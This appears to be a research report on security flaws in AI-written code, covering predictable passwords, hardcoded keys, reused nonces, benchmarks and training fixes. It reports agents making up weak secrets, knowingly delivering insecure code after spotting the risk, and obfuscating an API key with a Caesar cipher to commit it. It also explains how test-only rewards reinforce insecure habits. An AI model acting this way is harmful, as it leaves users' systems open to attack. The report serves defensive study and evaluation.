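Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model varies its answers, brings the probabilities of different tokens closer together but does not make them equal. At temperature T, the chance of each token is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's own probability for that token. If one character is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 0.7, it is still about 25 times as likely at 1.0.

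Irregular's 50 requests used a temperature of 0.7. A coding agent chose that value when it wrote the test scripts, and the researchers didn't notice at first. The most common password appeared in all ten requests at a temperature of zero, and in two of ten at 1.0, the highest setting Claude accepts. A temperature high enough to make every character equally likely would also make the rest of the answer gibberish.

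### Tests of other models

The security vendor Kaspersky had reported similar weaknesses in 2025, after generating 1,000 passwords with models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. According to SecurityBrief UK, 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's failed Kaspersky's own strength test.

After Irregular's study, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, generated 200 passwords with each of 40 models from 11 providers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of unique passwords, at 35%. The share was between 50% and 60% for the open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. GPT-5 models never repeated a password in this test, although one password appears twice in Irregular's 50 answers from GPT-5.2.

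Finding no repeats among 200 passwords is weak evidence that they are secure. If a model chose evenly from only a million passwords (about 20 bits of entropy), a sample of 200 would still contain no repeats about 98% of the time. GitGuardian found strong patterns in the passwords from every model, including models that never repeated a password. The same six-character sequence appeared in 96% of the passwords from Llama-3.3-70B.

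No published retest seems to cover models from the second half of 2026. Google and Anthropic declined to comment for Sky News' *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (2026), and Gizmodo had received no reply from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google when it published its story.

### What coding agents do

A coding agent can avoid the problem by running a command such as `openssl rand`, which outputs bytes from a cryptographic generator. Irregular found that agents did this inconsistently, but it describes individual runs without giving counts, so its findings don't show how often agents skip this step.

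Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually made up the password itself. In one run, it said in its displayed reasoning that the request was too simple to need a tool. With Opus 4.6, it usually ran a secure command when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up when asked to "suggest" one. Google's Gemini CLI showed the same difference. OpenAI's Codex sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes didn't, even with its reasoning effort set very high. In one run with an earlier model, Codex planned to confirm only the password's length and character set with the user first.

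Programmers often request work that needs a password without asking for one. Irregular found that some agents generated passwords securely when asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server". When asked to set up a MariaDB database server and configure its root user, they sometimes made up the password themselves. As with weak generators, the secure choice may depend on whether the request mentions security.

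Schneier (2026), in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, wrote that the predictability of these passwords is unsurprising, but that it is a problem because autonomous agents will be creating accounts. Irregular saw ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, make up a password while registering a new user on a website.

Some of the secrets ended up as fallback values in code. One program for a web service contained a line like this, with 24 hexadecimal digits in place of the dots:

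```python
API_KEY = os.environ.get("API_KEY", "sk-metrics-...")
```

If the environment variable is missing, the service accepts a key that anyone with the code can read. This fallback has the same fault as `changeme`, but it looks like a real key instead of a placeholder. It was recognizable as non-random because its digits alternated between numerals and letters throughout. A random string of that length would do so about once in 36 million times.

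Another agent wrote a Redis database password into a settings file and added a comment telling the user to change it before production. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found that agents often give such warnings instead of fixing the flaw. The researchers recreated 70 tasks in which agents had introduced flaws of many kinds, and ran them with GPT-5.6 models. The flaw returned in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those, the agent recognised the risk and still delivered the insecure code.

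Irregular calls the weakness of model-written passwords "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments", which is right about strings that a model writes as text. But prompts do affect whether an agent writes the string or runs a generator. For example, it makes a difference whether the prompt says "generate" or "suggest".

### How often these secrets appear in code

Passwords made up by models seem to be a small share of those in public code. GitGuardian trained a statistical classifier on the passwords from its 40 models, then applied it to 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed 28,000 of them, about one in 1,200, as written by a model. GitGuardian concluded that the problem is not widespread.

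That count could be too low or too high. GitGuardian set strict thresholds, so it probably missed some model-written passwords. But these passwords are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the count. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 2,000 would produce 17,000 false alarms.

The serious cases include about 1,800 `.env` files that contained at least one such secret, and some of these secrets were encryption keys. These files hold a program's settings and should normally stay out of a repository. It is less clear who put the secrets there. Of the 8,700 commits (saved sets of changes) with a password attributed to an Anthropic model, only 41 credited Claude as a co-author. An agent may have written many of the others, since that credit is optional, or people may have pasted in passwords from a chat.

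Models also repeat well-known placeholder secrets, as with the example key in the Rust study. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) examined 20,656 web applications that the company had generated with many different models. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Each model had its own set of secrets and example logins that it often repeated. Many of these secrets sign login tokens, so anyone who knows one can forge a token that gives them administrator access.

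Invicti asked for production-ready applications, so a request for demonstration code doesn't explain the placeholders. But each model had to return a complete set of files as text and had no way to run a random generator. The safe answer was to leave the secret out and make the program require one. Invicti sells a scanner that now tests for these secrets, so it has an interest in the finding, but it has published the applications for others to check. It also reports that most of the serious static-analysis alarms it checked by hand were false.

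The largest counts cover all hardcoded secrets, and models did not make up most of these. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. More than half matched the format of a particular service. Such a key may be perfectly random, but it is exposed once someone puts it in public code.

The same report gives a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that credit Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all commits. Its monthly rates for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people. A yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, cannot be higher than the worst month, so the yearly and monthly rates must be measured differently. The monthly trend is more useful to someone using an assistant now, because it suggests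 that most of the gap had closed by the end of 2025.

Commit size may also explain part of the gap. From April, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits, so the leak rate per line may have been similar. GitGuardian credits the later fall to better models or workflows and notes that it coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it also reports that the difference in commit size had disappeared by the end of the year, which could explain some of the fall. In its summary of the report, GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

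Popular set-up guides for MCP, a standard for connecting assistants to other tools, also contribute, because they recommend putting keys directly in configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files.

Deng and colleagues audited 200 applications that were running as public websites and in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers removed duplicates, checked the remaining candidates, and confirmed 1,186 flaws. At least one appeared in 91% of the applications.

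Cryptographic failures affected 36.5% of the applications, but that category is much broader than hardcoded secrets, which the study doesn't count separately. Of the 112 cryptographic failures, 33 were in configuration, and the researchers rated 28 of those critical. Exposed keys probably account for many of them.

Another 72 flaws arose because the agent left a security step to the user, such as keeping a secret file out of the repository or changing a default password. In one case, an agent wrote database backups into the project folder, and the user published them with everything else. Users sometimes asked for the flaw. In one project, the agent followed instructions in a file to disguise an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a small amount, so that the key could go into the repository.

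### Replacing a made-up secret

The model should not choose the secret or see it. An agent can have the operating system generate the value and send it straight to a secrets manager:

```sh
openssl rand -hex 32 | put-secret APP_KEY
```

Here `put-secret` stands for the command of the project's secrets manager. If the agent displays the value first, even a well-generated secret passes through the model provider's servers and may remain in a log on the programmer's computer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro warned Irregular's researchers not to use its password because it had passed through the provider's servers. Irregular objected that this misrepresents the risk, since the password was also weak, but both the exposure and the weakness are real problems.

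The program should then refuse to start without a proper secret:

```python
key = bytes.fromhex(os.environ["APP_KEY"])
if len(key) != 32:
    raise SystemExit("APP_KEY must be 64 hexadecimal digits")
```

The first line stops the program if the variable is missing or contains something like `changeme`, and the length check catches an empty value. In shell scripts and Docker Compose files, `${DB_PASSWORD:-text}` falls back to the text, while `${DB_PASSWORD:?text}` stops and shows the text as an error message.

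Error handling can undo this protection. In one application that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent had called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The surrounding code caught the error, and the application went on storing secrets without encrypting them.

The simplest check is to copy the repository to a clean machine and start the program without setting any environment variables. The program should stop with an error, both then and when the secret's variable is set but empty. These tests can't distinguish a randomly generated secret from 64 digits that a model wrote, so the reviewer also has to find out where the value came from. The agent's log should show the command that generated the secret, and the secret should not appear in the model's own text.

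If there is no log, repeating the set-up in a new session and comparing the two passwords can reveal that the model made them up. Two random 16-character passwords drawn from 70 characters match in three or more positions only about once in 700 comparisons, so that many matches would be suspicious. Fewer matches don't prove that either password is random.

Irregular advises security teams to replace any password that an assistant may have written. Editing the configuration file may not change the password. The standard MariaDB container, for example, reads its root password setting only when it first creates the database, so the old password still works if the setting is changed later. After changing the password in the database itself, the owner should check that logging in with the old one fails.

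## Testing an assistant for these flaws

Published flaw rates for assistants' cryptographic code vary widely, even within one language. Elsayed and colleagues found a critical flaw in two of 56 Rust encryption programs. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) classed all 27 of its Rust cryptography programs as insecure. Both studies included GPT-4o, so the models are unlikely to explain the gap. The studies differed much more in their tasks and in what they counted as a flaw.

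This kind of testing began in 2021, when Pearce and colleagues gave an early version of GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios. Elsayed and colleagues report that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had security flaws. The scenarios came from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, so the 40% rate applies to tasks prone to mistakes, not to everyday code. *LLM Security Guard for Code* (2024) describes a later study in which Copilot did not consistently repeat flaws that people had introduced, and it proposed the fix in about a quarter of cases.

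### Tasks, prompts and samples

A useful task has a secure solution and an insecure one that both work. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes both versions for every task. Both must pass the functional tests, while the secure version must also pass the security tests and the insecure version must fail at least one. Without this check, a suite may contain tasks that no assistant can fail, or that none can pass.

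*Last Secure Code Benchmark* adds another control. Its researchers pasted the lines of the official fix into vulnerable code as comments, which don't change how the program runs. If a security test then passes, it is matching text instead of observing behaviour. Some of the public tests they started from had this fault, so they rewrote the tests.

The same benchmark took the weaknesses it tests largely from MITRE's top 25, and none of its 24 categories covers keys, nonces or random numbers. The best agent's score of 25.1% therefore does not directly measure these flaws.

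The next decision is how much security guidance to include in the prompt. A prompt that doesn't mention security tests what the assistant does by default, one with a general reminder tests whether it can apply what it knows, and one with a list of rules tests whether it follows them. A suite should run the same tasks with each wording and report the results separately, because the differences can be large. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 1.1 percentage points. Prompts can also contain accidental hints, so Peng and colleagues avoided words like "safe" even in variable names.

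Each prompt also needs to be run several times. Flood ran prompts five times at a temperature of 1.0, and in 13.8% of tests the same model got full marks in one run and zero in another.

How many programs are enough depends on how rare the flaw is. If a fraction p of an assistant's programs have a flaw, the chance that n independent programs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

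So 300 clean programs show, with 95% confidence, that the flaw rate is below about 1%. But answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. With k tasks, m answers to each and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same task, the effective number of programs is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, thirty tasks with ten answers each give about as much information as 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 independent programs, compared with 300 for three hundred tasks with one answer each. Once a suite has enough repeats to show how much an assistant varies, adding new tasks is more useful than adding more repeats.

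The suite must then check that the code works, because a function that does nothing would pass a test for nonce reuse. It should classify each program as broken, working but insecure, or working and secure.

A test should report a separate rate for each flaw, as a share of the programs in which that flaw was possible. For nonce reuse, those are the programs that encrypt more than one message under the same key.

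### What each detector can see

Researchers detect flaws with static rules, a model judge or executable checks. A static rule searches code for a pattern. A model judge is a language model that reads the code and labels its flaws. An executable check runs the program and tests its behavior.

| Flaw | Static rules | Model judge | Executable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | Find a call to `random`, but not what the value is for | Can often infer the purpose from the surrounding code | Show whether a token repeats when the tester fixes the seed |
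| Repeated nonce | Find constants and calls that share a variable | Can follow a nonce between functions, but can't see how many copies will run | Compare the nonces of stored messages, including after a restart |
| Hardcoded key | Find text used directly as a key | Can recognise placeholders and fallback values | Show whether two separate installations can read each other's data |

Static rules can miss most of the weaknesses they target. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes an early benchmark in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of Copilot's samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%. When Peng and colleagues reran the static analyser from another benchmark, CyberSecEval, on 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable, it flagged only 562 of them again, because many were fragments with syntax errors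 or missing dependencies.

Sun and colleagues point out that a program that fails an executable security test is guaranteed to have a vulnerability. A program that passes may still have one, because the test covers only the inputs that the tester tried.

Random values seem hard to test this way, because a weak token looks like a strong one. But a tester can control the weak generator and see whether the token changes. This check works for many Python programs:

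```python
import random

def repeats_with_same_seed(make_token):
    random.seed(1)
    first = make_token()
    random.seed(1)
    return make_token() == first
```

One test sets Python's `random` module to the same seed before each of two calls to a token function. A function that uses `random.choices` returns the same token twice, while a sound one that uses `secrets` returns two different tokens because `secrets` ignores the seed. Unlike a static rule, the test doesn't flag a program for also using `random` to shuffle a list, because it compares only the tokens. It misses programs that create their own generator object or reseed from the clock, so a thorough tester would control those too.

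To check for hard-coded keys, the tester can install the program twice without configuring a secret. Each installation should either fail to start or generate a new random key. If one installation can decrypt the other's data, the key came from the code. An agent may also write a made-up key into a settings file, and this test misses that key if the tester copies the file to both machines. Comparing the keys the agent writes in repeated runs of the same task can reveal the problem.

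A task that tests nonces has to specify where the program stores them, such as in the first 12 bytes of each message, so that the test can find them.

### Cryptography in the general benchmarks

The best-known secure-coding benchmarks cover many kinds of weakness, and cryptography is a small part of them. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) uses static rules and, according to *CIPHER*, has no separate classification for cryptographic flaws. *SeCodePLT* (2024) combines executable tests with a model judge for some categories. *aiXamine* (2025) reports that the Python part of *SeCodePLT* has 1,345 samples in 27 CWE categories, one of which is faulty certificate checking.

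*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, each to write a complete web backend for one of 28 scenarios in one of 14 frameworks. Its tests attack the running service. This could expose a guessable login token, but it would not reveal a constant nonce in the service's database unless the test also read the database. None of these benchmarks seems to publish separate rates for weak generators, repeated nonces and hardcoded keys.

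CWEval has the most recent results. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues reported results for 32 models, each of which answered each of the 119 CWEval tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total. The share of answers that worked but were insecure was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 31% for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models in every family wrote more secure code, but the improvement was uneven, and some reintroduced flaws that their predecessors had avoided.

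Improper checking of digital signatures (CWE-347), a cryptographic flaw, was one of the worst categories. Among programs that worked, 73% in Go and 71% in C had this flaw, but only 4% in Python. The insecure programs accepted any algorithm from the HMAC family instead of requiring a particular one. The Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm when decoding a token, so nearly all the Python programs did. A test suite in one language may therefore measure the library's defaults as much as the model's knowledge, and its results may not apply to other languages.

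### CIPHER's three wordings

*CIPHER*, from February 2026, is a benchmark for cryptographic code with 150 Python tasks, each in three wordings. The neutral wording asks for production-ready code without mentioning security. The insecure wording adds the kind of bad advice that developers really give, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. The secure wording lists good practices and forbids known mistakes. Seven models answered each of the 450 prompts five times, which gave 2,250 programs per model.

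| Model | Insecure wording | Neutral wording | Secure wording | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
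| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| All seven | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 74.3% |

The figures are the share of programs with at least one detected flaw. With the secure wording alone, rates were 51.3% to 88.2%. In its impact statement, the paper reports that rates remained at 56% to 89% even with secure prompts, but that range combines all three wordings.

Asking for security seems to have achieved very little, since the pooled rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points from the neutral wording to the secure one. But this measure can hide a large effect on the flaw that a prompt warns about. Suppose a share t of programs have the targeted flaw and a share o have some other flaw, independently. The share with at least one flaw is

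1 − (1 − t)(1 − o).

If 60% of programs have some other flaw, cutting the share with the targeted flaw by three-quarters, from 40% to 10%, lowers the share with any flaw only from 76% to 64%.

*CIPHER* reports that the secure wording often discouraged the flaw it targeted, while other weaknesses remained. A warning about fixed IVs, for example, doesn't cover message authentication. In the Auckland study of Java programs, by contrast, the warnings covered every flaw the study counted, so the total could fall to zero.

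### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o labelled the programs using a list of 58 types of flaw, and had to quote the lines that showed each flaw. It judged every program several times, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers checked 210 programs by hand and found that 86.9% of the flaws it reported were real (precision) and that it found 85.3% of the real flaws (recall).

If those figures hold per program, correcting GPT-5.1's rate is simple:

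true rate = reported rate × precision / recall = 70.0% × 0.869 / 0.853 ≈ 71.3%.

The false alarms and the missed flaws almost cancel out.

However, the figures can't hold per program for every model. The judge flagged 89.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, so at a precision of 86.9%, false alarms would make up 11.7% of all its programs. But the same correction gives a true rate of 90.8%, which leaves only 9.2% of programs without a flaw, fewer than the supposed false alarms. The audit may have scored individual findings rather than whole programs, or its sample may have differed from Claude's code. The audit may also have covered only one model, because the paper describes the 210 programs as 9.33% of those judged. That matches one model's 2,250 programs, while 210 is only 1.3% of the full 15,750.

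GPT-4o may also share blind spots with the other OpenAI models it judged, as the paper acknowledges. But even a perfect judge would report high rates, because CIPHER's rules define flaws broadly. The most common finding was missing authentication, meaning no protection against tampering. This is often a real weakness, but it can be harmless in a function that performs one step of a larger design, if the calling code adds the protection.

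CIPHER's rules make an exception when the prompt assigns authentication to other code. But according to the published instructions, the judge receives only the program and the list of flaws, not the prompt it would need to apply that exception.

### CIPHER's results flaw by flaw

The appendix gives counts for individual flaws, which are more useful than the headline rate. The percentages in the table below are these counts divided by the number of programs, 2,250. They are slightly too high if the judge reported the same flaw twice in one program.

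| Flaw | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 21.2% | 27.9% | 18.0% | 27.3% |
| Hardcoded key | 9.2% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| Key stored unencrypted | 4.8% | 11.0% | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| Weak key derivation | 3.4% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Predictable salt or nonce | 3.2% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Repeated nonce | 3.6% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
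| Weak generator | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

These four models rarely used weak generators. GPT-5.1 had five cases in 2,250 programs, while CodeLlama, a much older model, had 237, or 10.5%. All four hardcoded keys far more often than they used weak generators. This fits the Java results, where models handled random numbers well but stored secrets badly.

Many of the tasks need no nonce or key, so these percentages don't show how often a model fails when a flaw is possible. If only a tenth of the tasks involved nonces, GPT-5.1's 80 cases of reuse would be 36% of the relevant programs. The counts also include responses to the insecure wordings, some of which encouraged the flaw. The appendix covers only about half of the findings. It has no row for fixed IVs, which CIPHER defines as a separate flaw, so the nonce figures are probably too low.

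### Why a small model scored best

Qwen2.5 Coder, with seven billion parameters, had a lower flaw rate than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could be better at cryptography, but it could also have written less code. If a program has c parts and each part has an independent chance q of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is

1 − (1 − q)^c.

If each part of a program has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, a program with five parts is flawed 41% of the time and one with 15 parts 79% of the time. The longer program may be written just as carefully, but it has more places where a flaw can occur. For example, a complete program that saves its key to a file might store it badly, a flaw that can't occur in a short function that receives the key from its caller.

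The counts fit this explanation fairly well. Qwen had more findings of missing authentication and weak generators than GPT-5.1. It did better on stored keys, key derivation and salts, which a minimal program may not contain. The model's small size alone doesn't explain the result, because the other two 7B models had rates of 76% and 77%.

Broken code could have the same effect, because CIPHER doesn't run the programs and can count one that fails immediately as free of flaws. It also publishes no program lengths, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Anyone with the programs could find out by checking that each one works and counting flaws only where they could occur.

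### Veracode's pass rates

Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, has published the most widely quoted rates. Its *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that code from more than 100 models contained a vulnerability in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56%. The best model in the newest group, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time.

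The overall rate in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) is a weak measure of how well assistants handle cryptography. The test has 80 tasks, divided equally among four weaknesses and four programming languages. The prompts don't mention security, and Veracode uses its own static analyser to determine which answers pass.

| Weakness | Spring 2026 pass rate | July 2026 pass rate |
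|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptographic algorithm | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% |
| Overall, as published | 55% | 56% |

Models do well at cryptography in this test, and the low overall rate comes from the two web and logging flaws. Each weakness has 20 tasks, so the overall rate should be the average of the four rates, which is 49% in both columns. The reported overall rate differs from this average, and Veracode's summaries don't explain why.

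The 87% figure is for CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky algorithm such as an obsolete cipher, so it doesn't cover the flaws discussed here. A program that uses AES-GCM with a hardcoded key and a constant nonce could pass, because AES-GCM is a sound algorithm.

Veracode sells scanners and recommends scanning AI-written code, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The counts may still be right, but Veracode's own analyser labels every answer, and the summaries don't include the analyser's error rate.

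### IOActive's 70%

In Flood's study, published by the security consultancy IOActive in 2026, 27 models and coding applications answered 730 prompts, and 72 automated detectors scored the answers. In the "insecure crypto" category, 70.2% of 756 answers were vulnerable, far more than the 13% failure rate that Veracode's figures imply for cryptographic algorithms.

The insecure cryptography category doesn't separate generators, nonces and keys, so it gives no rate for any of them. It affected 100% of the answers in Rust, Go and C#, but each of those results comes from a single prompt answered by 27 systems. When every system from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 fails the same prompt, the detector may be flagging something that all reasonable answers contain. Running the detector on an answer known to be secure, as Peng and colleagues did with their tests, would show whether this is happening.

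The rankings raise the same doubt as CIPHER's. StarCoder2 and the 7B version of CodeGemma scored above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the study didn't test whether the programs worked. The report is also inconsistent, giving the share of vulnerable Python code as 60.5%, 43.4% and 33.7% in different places.

Its comparison of models with coding applications is more useful. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when called directly and 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app. Even if the detectors are inaccurate, a gap that large suggests results for a bare model may not apply to an agent built on it.

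### A suite that would settle the question

No published suite combines current agents, realistic projects and separate rates for weak generators, repeated nonces and bad keys. Existing methods are good enough to build one. It would give agents whole repositories, with their usual tools, and ask for ordinary features. The agent would not see the security tests. The tasks could look like these:

| Request to the agent | Flaw it may expose | Executable check |
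|---|---|---|
| Add invitation links to a sign-up page | Weak generator | Fix the seed and compare two links |
| Shuffle the questions in a quiz | None, since `random` is acceptable | Confirm that the suite raises no alarm |
| Encrypt the notes field in customer records | Repeated nonce | Compare stored nonces after a restart and with a second copy running |
| Add login tokens to an existing service | Hardcoded or made-up key | Try one installation's tokens on another, and compare keys across runs |
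| Add a password-protected export | Constant salt or fast key derivation | Compare salts and record the iteration count |

The invitation links matter most for the open question about incidental randomness. Each such task should have a second version that adds an explicit requirement that the value be unguessable. If an agent passes the explicit version but fails the ordinary one, it can write the secure call but doesn't reliably use it when the requirement is unstated.

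Some test repositories should already contain a sound encryption helper, some a flawed one and some none, because Sun and colleagues found that agents copy flaws from surrounding code. In at least some tasks, the code that loads the key and the code that creates the nonce should be in different files.

With 100 tasks for each flaw, five runs of each task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the suite would be equivalent to 500 / 3 ≈ 167 independent programs per flaw. Finding no flaws would then put the rate below about 1.8%. Human reviewers should check a random sample of the programs without seeing the automated results. The sample must include programs that the automated checks did not flag, because otherwise nobody can estimate how many flaws those checks missed.

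Comparing the assistant with people would be the most expensive part. Professional programmers would need the same repositories, requests and hidden tests, and some would work without an assistant. If the true flaw rates were 10% and 20%, each group would need about 200 independent solutions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Perry and colleagues' study had 33 people with an assistant and 14 without.

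## Training and steering models towards safe choices

Adding a list of known misuses to the prompt removed every detected flaw from GPT-5.5's Java programs, but someone has to write the list and supply it each time. Changing the model itself could make the safe choice its default. Developers can change what a model learns from or what its training rewards, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can also adjust its internal computations as it writes. Several of these methods make models less likely to write working code, and most published results don't separate keys, nonces and random numbers from other flaws.

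### Where the habit comes from

Public code contains many short programs that show how to call an encryption library, often with a fixed key or nonce to keep the example simple. A model that learns to continue such code also learns the fixed values, as Gemini very likely did with the key "an example very very secret key".

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the static analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from a public training collection. Bandit flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%, for problems including hardcoded passwords and the broken hash function MD5. The researchers didn't check these results by hand, so some false alarms remain in the count.

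A rate of 6% can be consistent with models hardcoding a key in most of their answers to some tasks, because most functions have nothing to do with keys. A model learns about keys from the examples that contain them, and 31% of the Android applications that Egele and colleagues analysed had a constant key.

The clearest evidence of copying concerns a different flaw, path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied a vulnerable snippet that is widespread on GitHub and found that popular chatbots wrote code with the same flaw in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when the prompt asked for secure code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of the wider literature, found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output.

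Models may also learn good habits from public code. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found no examples of some types of flaw, and conjectures that this is because public encryption code often follows standard secure practice, which models then copy. Public code could plausibly teach both good and bad habits, since the examples for a single Rust library changed from a fixed nonce to a random one between two minor versions.

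### What a reward for passing tests teaches

After learning from existing code, many models go through reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. A common reward is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A program that generates login tokens with `random` passes the same tests as one that uses `secrets`, so both get a reward of 1 and the reward doesn't favor either.

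This reward can even strengthen an insecure habit. Suppose a model that needs a token writes working code with `random` 60% of the time, working code with `secrets` 20% of the time, and broken code otherwise. The model computes a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training changes each score in proportion to

p × (r − r̄),

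where p is the option's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. The table compares a reward for tests alone with one that takes away half a point for a weak generator.

| Program | Probability | Reward, tests only | Change in score | Reward with penalty | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, uses `random` | 0.6 | 1 | +0.12 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Works, uses `secrets` | 0.2 | 1 | +0.04 | 1 | +0.10 |
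| Broken | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.10 |

When the reward comes from tests alone, `random` gains three times as much as `secrets` because the model tries it three times as often. The model writes more reliable code but also prefers the weak generator more strongly. Once every attempt passes, r equals r̄ and training no longer changes the model. If the reward also includes the penalty, only `secrets` gains.

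Real training is more complicated because many decisions share the same parameters, so a lesson from one task can affect another. Some tests also favour the insecure program. For example, a test that compares an encrypted file with a stored result rewards a constant nonce. Still, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models in every family wrote more secure code, so something in their development helped.

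One experiment weakly supports the argument. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for security. Without that reward, 48.1% of its programs were secure after training, compared with 47.6% before. But the other rewards were for features such as length and format, not for passing tests.

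### Cleaner training data

The most direct remedy is to remove flawed examples before training. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4.4 million Python functions, 5% of which the analyser Semgrep flagged for problems of any kind. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones, then had both write the same 551,641 functions.

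Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The two models solved nearly the same share of HumanEval problems, 51% and 50% respectively.

Most of these flags were for poor style or maintainability. Judging by the published shares, security findings fell by 45%, from about 5,000 for the first model to 2,800 for the second, while findings of all kinds fell by 69%. Security findings may have fallen less because both models started as copies of one already trained on two trillion tokens of other text and code, which the researchers couldn't filter. The researchers also used Semgrep both to select the training data and to score the results, so the second model may have learned to avoid what Semgrep flags rather than insecure code in general.

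Filtering is less suited to the flaws this report covers. A filter that drops every call to `random` also drops simulations and games, where the call is correct. If a filter checks one function at a time, it can't detect that two functions share a nonce.

Developers can also repair flawed training examples instead of removing them. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), Quan, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite vulnerable functions, then checked the repairs with CodeQL and by reading a sample. Training on this material raised the share of a 7B model's programs that were both working and secure from 45.0% to 47.8% in Python, and from 28.9% to 32.7% in C and C++. However, *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that refining code to improve its security can introduce new weaknesses.

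### Pairs of flawed and fixed programs

*Large Language Models for Code* (2023) introduced SVEN, which trains two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. It trains them on pairs of programs that differ only in a security fix, which shows the model which lines matter. Each prefix is a short series of vectors that influences everything the model writes after it. The model's weights stay fixed, so a user can add or remove the prefix.

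In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reran SVEN on its original tests. With the secure prefix, CodeQL rated 93.7% of a 2.7B model's programs secure. The original study reported a rate of about 60% for a model without a prefix. The prefix also lowered the share of HumanEval problems the 2.7B model solved on the first attempt, from 14.0% to 11.7%.

SafeCoder changes a model's weights by mixing security pairs into instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns to follow requests. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports that about 90% of the resulting code was secure across 60 scenarios, roughly 30% more than with the same tuning without SafeCoder, and that performance on general benchmarks did not drop. The security data had only 465 examples, covering 23 types of weakness.

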